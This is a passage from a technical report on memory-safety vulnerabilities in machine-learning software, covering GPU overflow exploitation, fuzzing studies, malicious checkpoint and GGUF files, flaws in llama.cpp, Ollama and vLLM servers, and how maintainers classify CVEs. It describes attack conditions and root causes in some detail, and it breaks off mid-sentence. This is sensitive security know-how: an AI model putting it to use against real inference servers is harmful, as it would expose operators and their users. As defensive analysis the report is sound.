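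Like Centaur, GPU-Fuzz generates mainly valid arguments. It is good at finding calculations that fail at extreme sizes, but poorly suited to finding a missing check on an invalid index. Memcheck doesn't verify numerical results, so GPU-Fuzz won't detect a wrong answer that involves no invalid memory access.

### Exploiting GPU memory errors

A silent overwrite can corrupt a model's output. Researchers' views have changed over time on whether an attacker could also use one to take control of GPU code. Miele (2015), in *Buffer overflow vulnerabilities in CUDA*, showed that an overflow on an Nvidia GPU could overwrite function pointers, but found no concrete threat. Researchers at the time also believed that GPUs kept return addresses out of reach and stored instructions separately from data.

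Nvidia changed its GPU design considerably with the Volta generation in 2017. Guo, Zhang and Yang (2024), in *GPU Memory Exploitation for Fun and Profit*, studied this and later generations and found several weaknesses:

- An overflow in one memory space can reach another, and one thread can reach the local memory of a different thread.
- Return addresses are stored in local memory, where an overflow can change them.
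- The GPU allows a program to overwrite its own instructions and to run data as if it were instructions. CPUs have long had protection against both.
- Nvidia's driver loads one library at a fixed address even when address randomisation is on, which gives an attacker a known location for useful code.

Guo and colleagues attacked neural networks running on a GPU and changed their parameters. In the worst cases, the networks became no more accurate than random guessing. Guo and colleagues assumed that the application contained an overflow and started their attacks from it. The attacks are therefore good evidence of what an attacker could do with a suitable bug, but they don't show that PyTorch or TensorFlow has one. Guo and colleagues wrote that fuzzing had not yet revealed an exploitable memory error in the GPU code of these libraries, though they expected such errors to exist.

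GPU-Fuzz has since found out-of-bounds writes, but Li and colleagues didn't try to exploit them. A write that always lands gigabytes away and stores whatever the convolution computed may give an attacker little control over the address or the value.

In *WarpGuard*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) reports that Roels, Jacobs and Volckaert (2025), in *CUDA, Woulda, Shoulda*, used malicious input to redirect a GPU program through pieces of its own code. But Santos-Grueiro also points out that an overflow alone isn't enough to redirect a function's return. The compiler must have stored the return address in writable memory, the faulty write must be able to reach it, and the function must then load and use the damaged address. Compilers often merge small GPU functions into the kernel or keep return addresses in registers, where an overflow can't reach them. In an audit of 125 compiled GPU programs and components,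 86 had no return or indirect jump that an attacker could redirect. This is reassuring about one type of attack, but it doesn't cover overwritten instructions or corrupted tensors.

It's less clear how much of this applies to current hardware. Guo and colleagues tested GPUs from Volta to Ada Lovelace, but not Hopper (the H100's generation) or its successor, Blackwell. Li and colleagues ran GPU-Fuzz on an H100. They repeat the claim that GPUs don't protect instructions from being overwritten, but they cite the 2024 study for it rather than a test of their own. Two of them had worked on that study, so their paper doesn't independently confirm the claim.

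Part of the problem looks easy to fix. GPU page tables already contain a read-only setting for each page, and when Guo and colleagues switched it on by hand, the GPU blocked changes to that page. Nvidia's driver could do the same for every page that holds instructions. Preventing a GPU from running data as code would be harder, because the page tables have no setting for that. Guo and colleagues reported their findings to Nvidia in October 2023, and Nvidia acknowledged them, but neither their paper nor the later ones establish whether the driver has since changed.

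A memory error on the GPU can affect data outside it. A GPU has traditionally had its own memory, which limits what a faulty GPU kernel can reach, and each GPU program has its own page tables. However, recent versions of Linux and Nvidia's drivers let GPU code use the main computer's memory directly. *GHost in the Shell*, by Roh, Choi and colleagues, describes an attack that uses this feature. On such a system, a memory error in a GPU kernel could also expose or corrupt the program's data on the CPU side.

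## Memory errors in image parsers, model files and inference servers

Guo and colleagues started their GPU attacks from an overflow that they assumed an attacker could trigger. That assumption is often realistic in code that reads files and network messages, because the bytes come from strangers and the lengths and counts in them often determine how much memory the program allocates and how far it reads.

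Ordinary fuzzers work well on this code. A decoder takes a string of bytes, so the harness doesn't have to build tensors with matching shapes, and a folder of small valid files makes a good starting corpus. Coverage guidance also works better on a parser than on a classifier, because a parser branches on much of what it reads, such as the format version, colour depth and compression type.

### Two studies from 2017

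In *Summoning Demons*, Stevens, Hong and colleagues (2017) ran AFL on OpenCV, a widely used computer vision library, and on Malheur, which groups malware samples by their behaviour. They wanted to find wrong answers as well as crashes, since an attacker may prefer a program that keeps running but gives wrong answers. AFL detects only crashes, so they developed steered fuzzing, which turns a wrong answer into a crash.

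For face detection, they first made OpenCV exit normally whenever its image parser caused a segmentation fault, so that AFL would ignore those crashes. They then added a line that crashed the program if it found no face. AFL started from a photograph of a person and, after 10.1 million mutations, produced a valid JPEG that Google Photos displayed properly but OpenCV drew incorrectly, and OpenCV no longer found the face. The method worked in all five trials.

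Stevens and colleagues also used steered fuzzing to direct where a memory error wrote. Malheur wrote past the end of a buffer when it read certain corrupted archives. The researchers made it crash only if that write landed in its table of features, the numbers that describe every sample. One malicious archive could then change how Malheur grouped files that other people had submitted. The researchers switched off address randomisation for this demonstration, so an attacker would normally need a second bug that leaks an address.

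Stevens and colleagues found seven bugs: three in OpenCV, two in Malheur, one in scikit-learn (a Python machine-learning library) and one in libarchive (which Malheur uses to unpack its input). Four of them corrupted memory. Three received CVEs, but the bug that let an attacker change Malheur's features did not.

The study also tested a simple defence for OpenCV, which is to open each image with Python's imaging library first and reject any that fail to load. Only seven of the 3,197 images that crashed OpenCV got through, about 0.2%. (The paper gives 0.0022%, apparently a misplaced decimal point.) The filter can't stop the JPEG that hid a face, because that file is valid.

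*Security Risks in Deep Learning Implementations* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2017) examined TensorFlow, Caffe and Torch, the predecessor of PyTorch, and reported dozens of flaws, found mainly by fuzzing. Fifteen of the flaws received CVEs. All 15 were in packages the frameworks depended on, including 11 in OpenCV. Caffe depended on 137 libraries at the time, so developers could be exposed to bugs in libraries they had never heard of.

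One of the OpenCV flaws was in the code that reads BMP images. A BMP file can contain a palette, a list of colours that takes up four bytes for each colour. OpenCV set aside room for 256 colours, or

256 × 4 = 1,024 bytes.

The file also contains a count of the colours in its palette, and the decoder copied that many without checking that they would fit in the buffer. If the count was 300, the decoder would copy 1,200 bytes and write the last 176 past the end of the buffer.

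Xiao and colleagues made an image that used this overflow to open a remote shell from a sample classification program supplied with Caffe. A remote shell lets someone run commands on another computer, so submitting a picture was enough to take over the machine. The researchers don't say whether protections such as address randomisation were on, so it is hard to judge how well the attack would have worked elsewhere.

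Other flaws had milder effects. An OpenCV decoder used the height given in the file to calculate where to write, and could write outside the image. The developers fixed this by limiting the width, height and total number of pixels, which they calculated as a 64-bit integer to avoid an overflow. In numpy, the numerical library that TensorFlow uses, a padding function never finished when given an empty list. A crafted sound file could therefore hang a sample program that classifies city noises, without causing a memory error.

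Xiao and colleagues write that OpenCV's developers had not confirmed any of the vulnerabilities in the earlier study, but Stevens and colleagues write that the maintainers acknowledged three in January 2016. Both studies found that the code around a model could be easier to attack than the model's arithmetic. Xiao and colleagues add that a camera with a built-in classifier is less exposed than a service that accepts uploads, though someone who tampers with the sensor or imitates its messages could still supply malformed data.

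### Model files that run code by design

A model file can be dangerous even if its loader has no bugs. Python's standard method for saving objects, pickle, stores instructions for rebuilding them. These instructions can name a function and call it with arguments from the file, so a checkpoint in this format can run any command on the computer that loads it. Pickle is designed to work this way, and AddressSanitizer would not detect the attack because it involves no memory error.

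PyTorch has long used pickle for its checkpoints. To make loading them safer, it offers a `weights_only` option, on by default since version 2.6. This option replaces the general pickle reader with a restricted one that accepts only the instructions and object types needed to load a set of parameters, and refuses to call arbitrary functions. Other formats, such as safetensors, avoid the problem by storing no instructions.

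A restricted reader prevents a file from running code directly but can still contain memory errors. In January 2026, the PyTorch project disclosed one such error, CVE-2026-24747. GitHub's *PyTorch Vulnerable to Remote Code Execution via Untrusted Checkpoint Files* (2026) lists two missing checks in the `weights_only` reader.

A PyTorch checkpoint is an archive that stores numbers separately from the instructions that describe them. The instructions declare how many elements a block of numbers has, and in one bug, the code that read the archive didn't properly compare this count with the amount of data in the archive. For example, the instructions might declare 1,000 float32 elements, which need 4,000 bytes, when the archive holds only 400 bytes. A program that relied on the declared count would treat the next 3,600 bytes of memory as part of the tensor.

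The other missing check was on an object's type. The pickle instruction SETITEM stores a value under a key in a dictionary, and SETITEMS stores several at once. Both were on the approved list, but the reader carried them out without checking that the object was a dictionary. According to GitHub, applying them to other types could corrupt memory.

GitHub's advisory warns that a malicious checkpoint could run code, and gives the flaw a severity score of 8.8. It doesn't describe a working attack, and an attacker would have to persuade somebody to load the file. Debian's *CVE-2026-24747* calls the flaw a minor issue and lists the PyTorch packages in two Debian releases as still vulnerable. PyTorch fixed the flaw in version 2.10.0.

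The advisory labels the weakness as unsafe deserialization (rebuilding objects from a file) and code injection. Neither is a type of memory error, so anyone counting memory errors by searching for the usual labels, such as out-of-bounds write, would miss this one.

### Sizes and counts in GGUF files

GGUF, the format llama.cpp reads, doesn't use pickle, but its loader is native code and has had a series of memory errors. According to SonarSource (2025), a GGUF file begins with the letters "GGUF", a four-byte version number and an eight-byte tensor count.

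In *Breaking Local AI Runtimes*, Tokarev and Itach (2026) explain that the loader uses the counts, shapes and types in the file's header to decide how much memory to allocate and how far to read. If the loader doesn't check these values against the actual length of the data, it can read or write out of bounds, or calculate a size that wraps around.

Developers have fixed such errors several times. Willison's *GGML GGUF File Format Vulnerabilities* quotes the researcher Neil Archibald, who reported in January 2024 that the GGML library did too little validation and had "potentially exploitable memory corruption vulnerabilities". Patches arrived within six days. In July 2025, the project disclosed the overflow that scored 8.9, which the CVE record places in the function that reads a GGUF file.

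The fix for that overflow was incomplete and left another flaw in the same function. Intruder, a security company that tracks CVEs, says the patch "overlooked some areas". A size calculation could still overflow, so the program allocated too small a buffer and then wrote at least 528 bytes from the file past its end. The project fixed this in build b8146, in early 2026. The overflow that returned 4 megabytes instead of exabytes dates from the same period.

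*Security Advisory* (2026), posted to the public oss-security mailing list in May 2026, reported further problems, including an alignment value with no upper limit. A GGUF file can require its data to start at a multiple of a given number, and the loader rounds positions up to fit. The loader checked that this number was a nonzero power of two but accepted enormous values. According to the advisory, the rounding could then overflow on a 32-bit system and make the loader read from the wrong place in the file. The advisory rates the flaw critical, which seems high, since few people run language models on 32-bit computers.

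These errors recur because each patch corrects particular calculations, while the format lets an attacker set many numbers that the loader adds and multiplies. A general rule, such as rejecting any tensor that extends past the end of the file, would prevent more errors than another check on a single multiplication.

Other programs that read GGUF files can contain the same errors. Ollama, a popular tool for running models locally, had an out-of-bounds read that researchers at the security company Cyera named Bleeding Llama. *Bleeding Llama* (Suiche, 2026) describes it as a memory leak through quantisation, the conversion of a model's parameters to a smaller data type. As with Heartbleed, someone without an account on the server could use it to get data from the program's memory.

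Ollama is written mostly in Go, which checks array accesses, but it passes some work to C code. Ventuzelo (2025), in *Breaking AI Inference Systems Lessons From Pwn2Own Berlin*, identifies the boundary between Go and C as a source of memory-safety risk, along with Ollama's model loader and network interface. His team found seven vulnerabilities in Ollama between October 2024 and February 2025, only some of which involved memory.

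### The ten llama.cpp flaws presented in August 2026

Tokarev and Itach of Cyera presented ten flaws in llama.cpp, which Ollama, LM Studio and many other programs rely on, at the DEF CON 34 security conference. The researchers focused on three places where outside input reaches manually managed memory: the GGUF reader, the connection to Android apps, and llama-server, the inference server that comes with llama.cpp.

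Most of the flaws matter only in certain set-ups. The table groups nine of them by the conditions an attacker needs.

| Part of llama.cpp | What the code failed to ensure | When it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Text-generation requests | That a setting wasn't a huge negative number | The server accepts requests from untrusted people |
| Requests during idle sleep (two flaws) | That the model was still in memory | The operator has turned on idle sleep |
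| Saved-state files (two flaws) | That sizes and identifiers in the file were valid | The attacker can write to the server's save directory |
| Batch allocation | That a calculated size hadn't wrapped round | A program passes unchecked sizes to the library |
| Old Android wrapper (three flaws) | Correct release of memory, correct use by several threads, and safe handling of a bad model file | An app still uses the old wrapper |

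The first of these flaws requires the least from an attacker. According to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-43628* (2026), it was in the DRY sampler, which reduces repetition in a model's output. A request could set one of the sampler's lengths to −2,147,483,648, the smallest signed 32-bit integer. This made a calculation wrap around, and the server read memory before the start of a buffer. The error could crash the server for all its users. It could also change the next-word probabilities by mixing in values from that memory, which would be harder to notice.

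A similar flaw, not among the ten, had a worse effect. Averlon's *CVE-2026-21869* describes a setting for how much old text the server should discard when a conversation fills the available space. The server accepted a negative number and wrote outside its buffer. As in TensorFlow's EditDistance, the code did not enforce a lower bound, and here the number came from a network request.

The saved-state flaws involve files that store the server's progress through a conversation. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-43629* (2026) describes a write whose size the server took from such a file without checking for overflow. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-43630* describes a related flaw that let a file trigger an out-of-bounds read, which could put memory addresses in the server's logs. To exploit either flaw, an attacker must already be able to write to the directory where the server keeps these files, so Red Hat rates the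 read's impact as only a small loss of confidentiality. The risk would be greater if an operator shared that directory between customers.

INCIBE's *CVE-2026-43627* (2026) describes the batch allocation flaw, an unchecked multiplication like the one in the 65,537-row array example. The remaining flaws in the table were in sample code for Android. In one, described in NVD's *CVE-2026-43622*, the program allocated memory with C's `malloc` but released it with C++'s `delete`, which can damage the allocator's records. Another, described in Red Hat's *CVE-2026-70639 llama.cpp* (2026), let a malicious model file crash the app. The project replaced this code in December 2025, but many apps had copied it, and updating llama.cpp doesn't fix apps that still use their copy.

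### A server that frees its model too early

The two idle-sleep flaws, both rated 9.2, were uses of freed memory. llama-server has an option, `--sleep-idle-seconds`, that unloads the model after a period without requests and reloads it when the next one arrives. This saves memory on a shared GPU. The error depends on two threads doing the following in an unlucky order:

1. A worker thread receives a request and checks that the server is awake.
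2. The worker releases its lock and starts reading the request, which takes a while if the request is long.
3. The main thread decides that the server is idle and frees the model, including its vocabulary, the table that converts text to numbers.
4. The worker finishes reading and looks up the text in the vocabulary, which no longer exists.

When the main thread freed the model, it cleared some of its pointers but not the worker's pointer to the vocabulary. The worker had checked that the model was available, but nothing kept it available until the worker finished. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-43632* (2026) lists six types of request that could trigger the same problem in a slightly different way, which is why there are two CVEs.

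Red Hat's *CVE-2026-43631* states that the flaw lets remote attackers execute code, but only during the narrow window when the server goes to sleep. Tokarev and Itach demonstrated less than this on the server. In about one of every hundred attempts, they placed data of their choice in the freed memory and made the server use it as an address. They write that to run code, they would still have to get past randomised addresses and other obstacles. On Android, they report full code execution through a different use of freed memory.

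As of June 2026, five of the ten flaws had no fix, including the two in the idle-sleep option. Tokarev and Itach reported their first finding in July 2025. The project closed several of their reports without a patch, and Tokarev and Itach have published their own patches. Operators of unpatched servers can avoid the idle-sleep flaws by leaving that option off.

### A check that empty tensors skipped

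llama.cpp can spread a model over several computers. Each one runs a small program, the RPC server, which stores tensors and does calculations for the others. ("RPC" stands for remote procedure call, a request for another computer to run a function.) This component is optional, and people who use llama.cpp on a single computer normally have no reason to start it.

In November 2026, the security company VulnCheck disclosed CVE-2026-137567, an out-of-bounds write in llama.cpp's RPC server. The bug affects requests to copy one tensor into another (Faisal, 2026, *Critical llama.cpp Flaw Lets Attackers Run Code on AI Servers*). The server normally checks that the destination lies inside one of its buffers, but if the destination had zero elements, it skipped the check and still carried out the copy.

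The client supplied both the number of elements and the destination address, and the server had no reason to assume that they were consistent. Because the server skipped the address check for empty tensors, an address outside the buffer went unchecked. Skipping the check probably seemed harmless, since an empty tensor takes up no memory and there should be nothing to copy. The safe approach is to check the address whatever the size, or to refuse the copy if the sizes differ.

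The RPC server has no authentication, so anyone who could connect to it could send such a request. It also sends clients the addresses of its buffers, which removes much of the protection of address randomisation. ThreatRoundup's *CVE-2026-137567* (2026) gives the flaw a score of 9.3 and reports no public exploit. The flaw affects builds b11450 to b12657 and is fixed in b12658.

An earlier flaw in the same component had almost the same cause. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-34159*, the server skipped every bounds check on a tensor if the field that identifies its buffer was 0. In both cases, a value that meant "nothing here" disabled validation of other values that the attacker also controlled. NVD's *CVE-2026-78147* records another flaw in the function affected by CVE-2026-34159, involving the field that specifies the operation.

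The project's documentation describes the RPC server as "fragile and insecure" and warns against running it on an open network. Faisal points out that operators often expose it on internal networks larger than they realise, where an intruder who controls one computer can reach it. Network settings also determine who can attack LMCache, which stores and reuses a language model's intermediate results. The Hacker News' *Unpatched Critical LMCache Flaw Lets Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code Remotely* (2026) reports that outsiders can run code on LMCache's multiprocess server only if the server listens on an address that other machines can reach.

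### A malformed tensor in a vLLM request

vLLM is an inference server that many organisations use to serve language models. Most requests to it contain text, which the server converts into lists of numbers called embeddings. It can also accept the embeddings themselves, as a tensor that the client has already prepared. In versions 0.10.2 to 0.11.0, a malformed tensor of this kind could make the server write outside a buffer.

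The problem arose with sparse tensors, which save space by storing only the non-zero values and their positions. Converting one to an ordinary dense tensor means allocating the full array and writing each value at its position. Suppose the shape is (4, 5), so the dense tensor has 20 elements, and the file gives a value the position (7, 0). The calculation from the EditDistance example gives

7 × 5 + 0 = 35,

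which is well past the last element, number 19. PyTorch can check that every position is inside the shape, but leaves this check off by default because it takes time.

GitHub's *vLLM deserialization vulnerability leading to DoS and potential RCE* (2025) describes how the server loaded a tensor with `weights_only` on, confirmed that the result was a tensor and accepted only three data types. The server then converted the tensor to dense form without checking the positions stored in it. The restricted loader refused to run code from the file, but a tensor it loads can still contain invalid positions, and vLLM was written on the assumption that PyTorch would reject them.

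This flaw, CVE-2025-62164, resulted from defensible decisions by two projects. PyTorch turned off a check on sparse tensors to save time for programs that build them correctly, and vLLM passed tensors from strangers to PyTorch. vLLM's original advisory gives PyTorch 2.8.0 as the version that turned the check off, but its follow-up gives a version around 2.0.

The first fix, in vLLM 0.11.1, disabled embeddings in requests by default. This protected most servers, but not those whose operators turned the feature back on. GitHub's *vLLM introduced enhanced protection for CVE-2025-62164* (2026) calls the fix insufficient. Version 0.13.0 added the missing check on positions.

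The remaining problem later received its own identifier. NVD's *CVE-2026-56340* (2026) mentions possible memory corruption, but NIST's severity assessment includes only loss of availability, meaning a crash. GitHub's assessment also includes the possibility that an attacker could read and change data. Neither record includes a demonstration of code execution.

### What fuzzing has found in file loaders

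The most direct test of these loaders comes from Yegorov, Kobrin and colleagues (2024) at the Ivannikov Institute for System Programming in Moscow. In *Python Fuzzing for Trustworthy Machine Learning Frameworks*, they fuzzed PyTorch 1.13, TensorFlow 2.11 and h5py 3.8 with Atheris, and compiled the native code with AddressSanitizer. The Python library h5py handles HDF5, a format in which Keras, a part of TensorFlow, can save models. Each test stopped after 24 hours, or sooner if it had reached no new code for an hour.

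The harness for PyTorch was very simple. It wrote the fuzzer's bytes to a file and called `torch.jit.load`, which opens models that include their operations as well as their parameters. For h5py, the harness opened the bytes as an HDF5 file. The results were:

| Target | Crashes recorded | Distinct bugs |
|---|---|---|
| PyTorch's `torch.jit.load` | 345 | 2 |
| h5py's file opener | 190 | 1 |
| TensorFlow's input, audio, image, string and Keras functions | 0 | 0 |

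All three bugs were in code that other projects maintain. The two PyTorch crashes, a null-pointer dereference and an invalid read, were in FlatBuffers, a library for storing structured data. The h5py bug was an out-of-bounds read in HDF5 itself. Yegorov and colleagues reproduced all three by fuzzing the C and C++ interfaces directly, so the Python harnesses had found no bugs that native harnesses would have missed. They sent fixes to PyTorch and HDF5.

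A program called Casr reduced the 535 crashes to three bugs. It built a report for each crash, removed the standard library and fuzzer functions from the stack traces, and counted crashes as one if their remaining traces were identical. Producing the reports for PyTorch took just over an hour, mostly because Atheris is slow to start. Comparing them took two seconds.

TensorFlow's clean result may reflect the tests as much as TensorFlow itself. Its developers had already written fuzzing harnesses, but the ones that decode images and sounds had compilation problems and never joined OSS-Fuzz, Google's continuous fuzzing service for open-source projects. In earlier work, Yegorov and colleagues got them to compile and found an endless loop in the code that reads WAV files. PyTorch had no such harnesses. The group wrote some in C++ for PyTorch and its companion library torchvision, and found many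 errors in both and in the libraries they depend on.

The study tested only some of PyTorch's entry points, including `torch.jit.load` but not the `weights_only` reader, so it could not have found the two missing checks behind CVE-2026-24747.

### Which flaws came from fuzzing

Fuzzing found most of the older flaws in this section, but there is much less evidence that it found the recent ones.

| Flaws | How researchers found them |
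|---|---|
| OpenCV, Malheur and libarchive, 2017 study | Mostly fuzzing with AFL |
| scikit-learn, 2017 study | Reading the code, because AFL didn't work with Python |
| Framework dependencies with 15 CVEs, 2017 | Mainly fuzzing |
| FlatBuffers and HDF5, 2024 study | Fuzzing with Atheris |
| PyTorch's `weights_only` reader | Not stated |
| Ten llama.cpp flaws | Code audit |
| llama.cpp's RPC server, CVE-2026-137567 | Not stated |
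| vLLM's embeddings, CVE-2025-62164 | Not stated |

For the `weights_only` flaw, GitHub credits the researcher Ji'an Zhou, but MITRE's *CVE-2026-24747* (2026) lists the method of discovery as "UNKNOWN". The vLLM advisory names the AXION team but doesn't describe its method. Some of these researchers may well have used a fuzzer.

The idle-sleep flaws would be hard for a typical fuzzer to find. A libFuzzer harness usually finishes one input before it starts the next, so the server would never go to sleep halfway through a request. Tokarev and Itach found the flaws by reading how the server creates and destroys its objects, then imagining two threads running those steps at once. They wrote a test only after they had a likely sequence, and used AddressSanitizer to confirm that one thread was reading memory another had freed.

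Other loaders can also be fuzzed, but they need a better harness than the one for `torch.jit.load`. A PyTorch checkpoint is a compressed archive, and random changes to its bytes will often make it unreadable before the loader gets to the pickle instructions. A harness could instead mutate the instructions and the declared sizes separately, then pack them into a valid archive. For vLLM, it could build sparse tensors with positions outside their shapes. For the RPC server, it would need to send a sequence of messages, because a copy request can work only after earlier requests have created the buffers.

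## Deciding which crashes are security vulnerabilities

When a fuzzer crashes a program, it records the input and the place where the program stopped. A developer then has to work out whether the crash is a vulnerability, a process called triage. It has five steps:

1. Reproduce the crash in the version that people install, through a function they can call.
2. Remove duplicates, since one missing check can crash many functions.
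3. Find the cause. A patch that treats only the symptom can leave the same error a few lines away, as happened in llama.cpp's GGUF reader.
4. Work out who can trigger it, by tracing the bad value back to a script, a file or a network request.
5. Work out what that person gains, compared with what they could already do.

Software can automate much of the process up to finding the crash's cause. The last two steps depend on how people use the library, and maintainers and researchers often disagree about them.

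### The segmentation faults IvySyn found

Of the 135 crashes that IvySyn reproduced from Python, the 59 segmentation faults were the most likely to be memory errors, so Christou used AddressSanitizer to look for their causes. Four of the faults were in PyTorch's GPU kernels, which AddressSanitizer can't check.

| Cause | TensorFlow | PyTorch |
|---|---|---|
| Null-pointer read | 15 | 7 |
| Null-pointer write | 3 | 3 |
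| Read at an address the caller may control | 6 | 12 |
| Other invalid read on the heap | 0 | 4 |
| Write at an address the caller may control | 1 | 0 |
| Write outside a heap buffer | 1 | 3 |
| Not analysed | 0 | 4 |
| All | 26 | 33 |

About half of the 55 analysed faults were null-pointer dereferences, which usually only crash the program. Christou considers the other 27 (8 in TensorFlow and 19 in PyTorch) more serious because an attacker might be able to choose what the program reads or overwrites. Those 27 make up a fifth of the 135 crashes, and only five of them were writes.

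Even these 27 are far from working attacks, and Christou did not build a full exploit for any of them. AddressSanitizer reports the address of a bad access, but it doesn't show how freely an attacker could choose that address. A bad read leaks data only if the program keeps running afterward and returns the result to the attacker.

The CVEs didn't follow this ranking. Of the 39 that IvySyn's bugs received, 22 were for aborts and 17 for segmentation faults. Two of the bugs that Christou examines in detail show the mismatch. PyTorch's `_remove_batch_dim` inserts an eight-byte number into a list at a position the caller supplies. It checked neither the number nor the position, so a caller could write a chosen value outside the list's memory. Christou mentions no CVE for this bug. TensorFlow's `DeleteSessionTensor` expects a single value, and an internal check stopped the program if it got a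 tensor of another shape. This bug received a CVE, although it doesn't corrupt memory.

TensorFlow's list of security advisories credits Christou and a colleague from the same laboratory with 42 entries in 2022, so most or all of the 39 CVEs were probably for TensorFlow. But PyTorch had more than twice as many of the serious segmentation faults, so the difference in CVEs probably has more to do with how readily each project issued them than with how safe its code was.

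### What the maintainers count

The operations that make up a TensorFlow model can read and write files, use the network and start other programs, according to an older version of TensorFlow's security policy. An attacker who can supply the model therefore doesn't need a memory error to do harm. The current policy equates running an untrusted model with running untrusted code, and recommends a sandbox. It counts memory corruption in an operator as a vulnerability only if an attacker can reach and exploit it through "production-grade, benign models".

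Under this test, the attacker supplies only data, and that data must reach the faulty kernel through a model that isn't malicious. IvySyn's script for EditDistance would not be enough, because the script itself sets the negative indices. The bug would count as a vulnerability if a published model calculated those indices from something a user typed or uploaded, and the user could exploit the result.

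The policy also requires anyone who reports memory corruption in a TensorFlow model to demonstrate an exploit against one of the models that Alphabet, Google's parent company, has published. The report must also explain who could carry out the attack and what they would gain.

TensorFlow's maintainers consider eight input file formats safe to accept from untrusted sources, including PNG, BMP, GIF and WAV. JPEG is not on the list, so a service that uses TensorFlow to decode users' JPEGs is supposed to do so in a sandbox.

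PyTorch's *Security Policy*, as shipped with PyTorch 2.6, also describes models as programs. It has no specific rule about memory errors in operators. It calls loading a checkpoint with `weights_only` "secure to our knowledge", but warns that this has a larger attack surface than using the safetensors format. When memory errors were found in that loader in 2026, the project accepted them as a vulnerability, in line with its policy.

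llama.cpp's developers narrowed their definition in January 2026. llama.cpp's *Security Policy* now lists the directories where a flaw can count, including the core library and most of the server. Anything elsewhere is an ordinary bug. The table compares the three policies.

| | TensorFlow | PyTorch 2.6 | llama.cpp, early 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory error triggered by a malicious model | Does not count | Generally doesn't count, though the project accepted the `weights_only` flaw | Unclear, but the project has accepted errors in the GGUF reader |
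| Crash that only interrupts a service | Does not count if a model causes it | No specific rule | Does not count in the server |
| Network features meant for internal use | Do not count | Do not count | RPC server does not count |
| Proof required for a memory error | Exploit against an Alphabet model | No specific rule | Working proof of concept |

llama.cpp's policy contradicts itself about llama-server. It tells people not to use the server on an untrusted network, and adds that none of the topics in that part of the document count as vulnerabilities. But the server is also on the list of covered code. The developer ngxson (2026), in *security*, a discussion of the change, wrote that the server's security programme should cover only "public network deployment". The example given of a flaw that would still count was CVE-2026-21869, the out-of-bounds write that a negative number in a request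 could cause. Debian's *Bug#1125060* (2026) notes that this flaw had no fix when the CVE appeared.

A volunteer project can reasonably decline to treat crashes as security vulnerabilities, since an operator can restart a server automatically. But a memory error often looks like only a crash at first, and a maintainer who closes the report then may never learn that a different input could leak data.

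### Whether user input reaches these functions

Researchers reply that an attacker may not need to supply a model or a script, because applications pass their users' input to the library. Christou's main example is Watson Discovery, an IBM document search and analysis service that uses TensorFlow. IBM wrote in a security bulletin that an attacker could exploit a TensorFlow vulnerability "by sending a specially-crafted request". Users of such a service have no permission to run code on it, so a memory error there could let an attacker cross a trust boundary.

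The vLLM flaw is another example, since the model was harmless and the attacker supplied only a malformed tensor. A policy of dismissing every operator bug on the grounds that only a malicious program could trigger it would have wrongly dismissed this one.

Christou doesn't show that a request to Watson Discovery can reach any of the kernels that IvySyn crashed. Watson Discovery's users send documents and queries, and IBM's code presumably decides the shapes and data types of the resulting tensors. Random dimension sizes caused more of IvySyn's crashes than any other mutation, and few applications let users set those sizes directly. IBM's bulletin is weak evidence that Watson Discovery is exposed, because a company that ships TensorFlow may repeat the wording of a CVE without checking its own product.

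TensorFlow's maintainers are therefore right to ask whether an attacker's data can reach the faulty code through a harmless model. Their demand for an exploit is harder to defend, because a sanitizer can confirm an out-of-bounds write in minutes, while a working exploit might take a specialist weeks. A flaw might also be reachable only through a company's private model, which wouldn't count as proof because Alphabet didn't publish it.

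Auditors tend to take a broader view of what counts as a security problem. Trail of Bits' *PyTorch ExecuTorch Security Assessment* (2026) lists at least 36 findings in ExecuTorch, PyTorch's software for running models on phones and other small devices. They include an out-of-bounds write in a matrix multiplication operator and unlimited memory allocation when loading an untrusted model file. An audit is meant to find weaknesses before anyone knows how to exploit them, so the threshold for reporting a bug is lower. A lower threshold also better suits software that other developers will build into products its maintainers never see.

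The maintainers of TensorFlow and PyTorch fix many bugs without calling them vulnerabilities. People who install the latest version still get the fixes, but without a CVE or an advisory, those who stay on an old version may not know they need them.

### TensorFlow's advisories from 2020 to 2023

TensorFlow's advisories are the longest record of how one machine-learning library classified its crashes. They are numbered up to 200 for 2021 and 170 for 2022, but only 20 for 2023, and the list contains no advisories from later years.

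Many of these vulnerability reports don't describe memory errors. In 2022, dozens were for failed internal checks, others were for divisions by zero, and one was for an insecure temporary file.

Christou counts more than 280 TensorFlow CVEs in 2021 and 2022 and relates them all to memory safety, which is too broad for this list. The number also seems too low, because the two years' advisories add up to 370. The likely reason is the date of the count. TensorFlow published its advisories in batches, and the first 84 of 2022 covered flaws fixed by version 2.9. The next batch covered versions up to 2.10. Someone counting between the two would have found

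200 + 84 = 284.

*On Security Weaknesses and Vulnerabilities in Deep Learning Systems* (Lai, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports a rise from 34 vulnerabilities in 2020 to 243 in 2021 and 407 by 10 January 2023, and describes the growth as exponential. The last two figures are close to running totals of the advisories.

| Year | Advisories | Total since 2020 | Count by Lai and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
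| 2020 | 34 | 34 | 34 |
| 2021 | 200 | 234 | 243 |
| 2022 | 170 | 404 | 407 |
| 2023 | 20 | 424 | Not covered |

If the counts are running totals, TensorFlow gained 209 CVEs in 2021 and 164 in 2022, so the pace was already slowing. Small gaps between the last two columns are to be expected because advisories and CVEs don't always match one to one.

A looser definition of a vulnerability gives a much larger number. Lai and colleagues also searched TensorFlow's code changes for words such as "crash", "overflow" and "validation" to find vulnerabilities that had no CVE. Their total for TensorFlow was 2,154.

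The dates don't show whether the stricter policy caused the drop to 20 advisories in 2023. A copy of TensorFlow's policy from November 2019 already describes models as programs, so that principle was in place before the years with the most advisories. The "production-grade, benign models" test appears in a copy indexed in May 2024, so the maintainers could have added it before, during or after the drop.

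The number of people looking for bugs probably mattered too. Teams at two Chinese companies, Qihoo 360 and Baidu, reported most of the 200 flaws in 2021, and Christou's laboratory reported about a quarter of those in 2022. If a few such groups move to other projects, the count can fall sharply even though the code is no safer. TensorFlow still had bugs, since Qin and colleagues found 22 new ones in version 2.19.

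### CVEs that don't follow the policies

A project's policy doesn't stop other organisations from assigning CVEs to flaws in its code. Tokarev and Itach couldn't complete the disclosure of their ten llama.cpp flaws with the maintainers, so they went to VulnCheck, which assigned the CVEs. CVELogic lists another flaw, with a score of 9.8, in the RPC server that llama.cpp's policy warns against exposing.

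Some of these records are inconsistent or plainly wrong:

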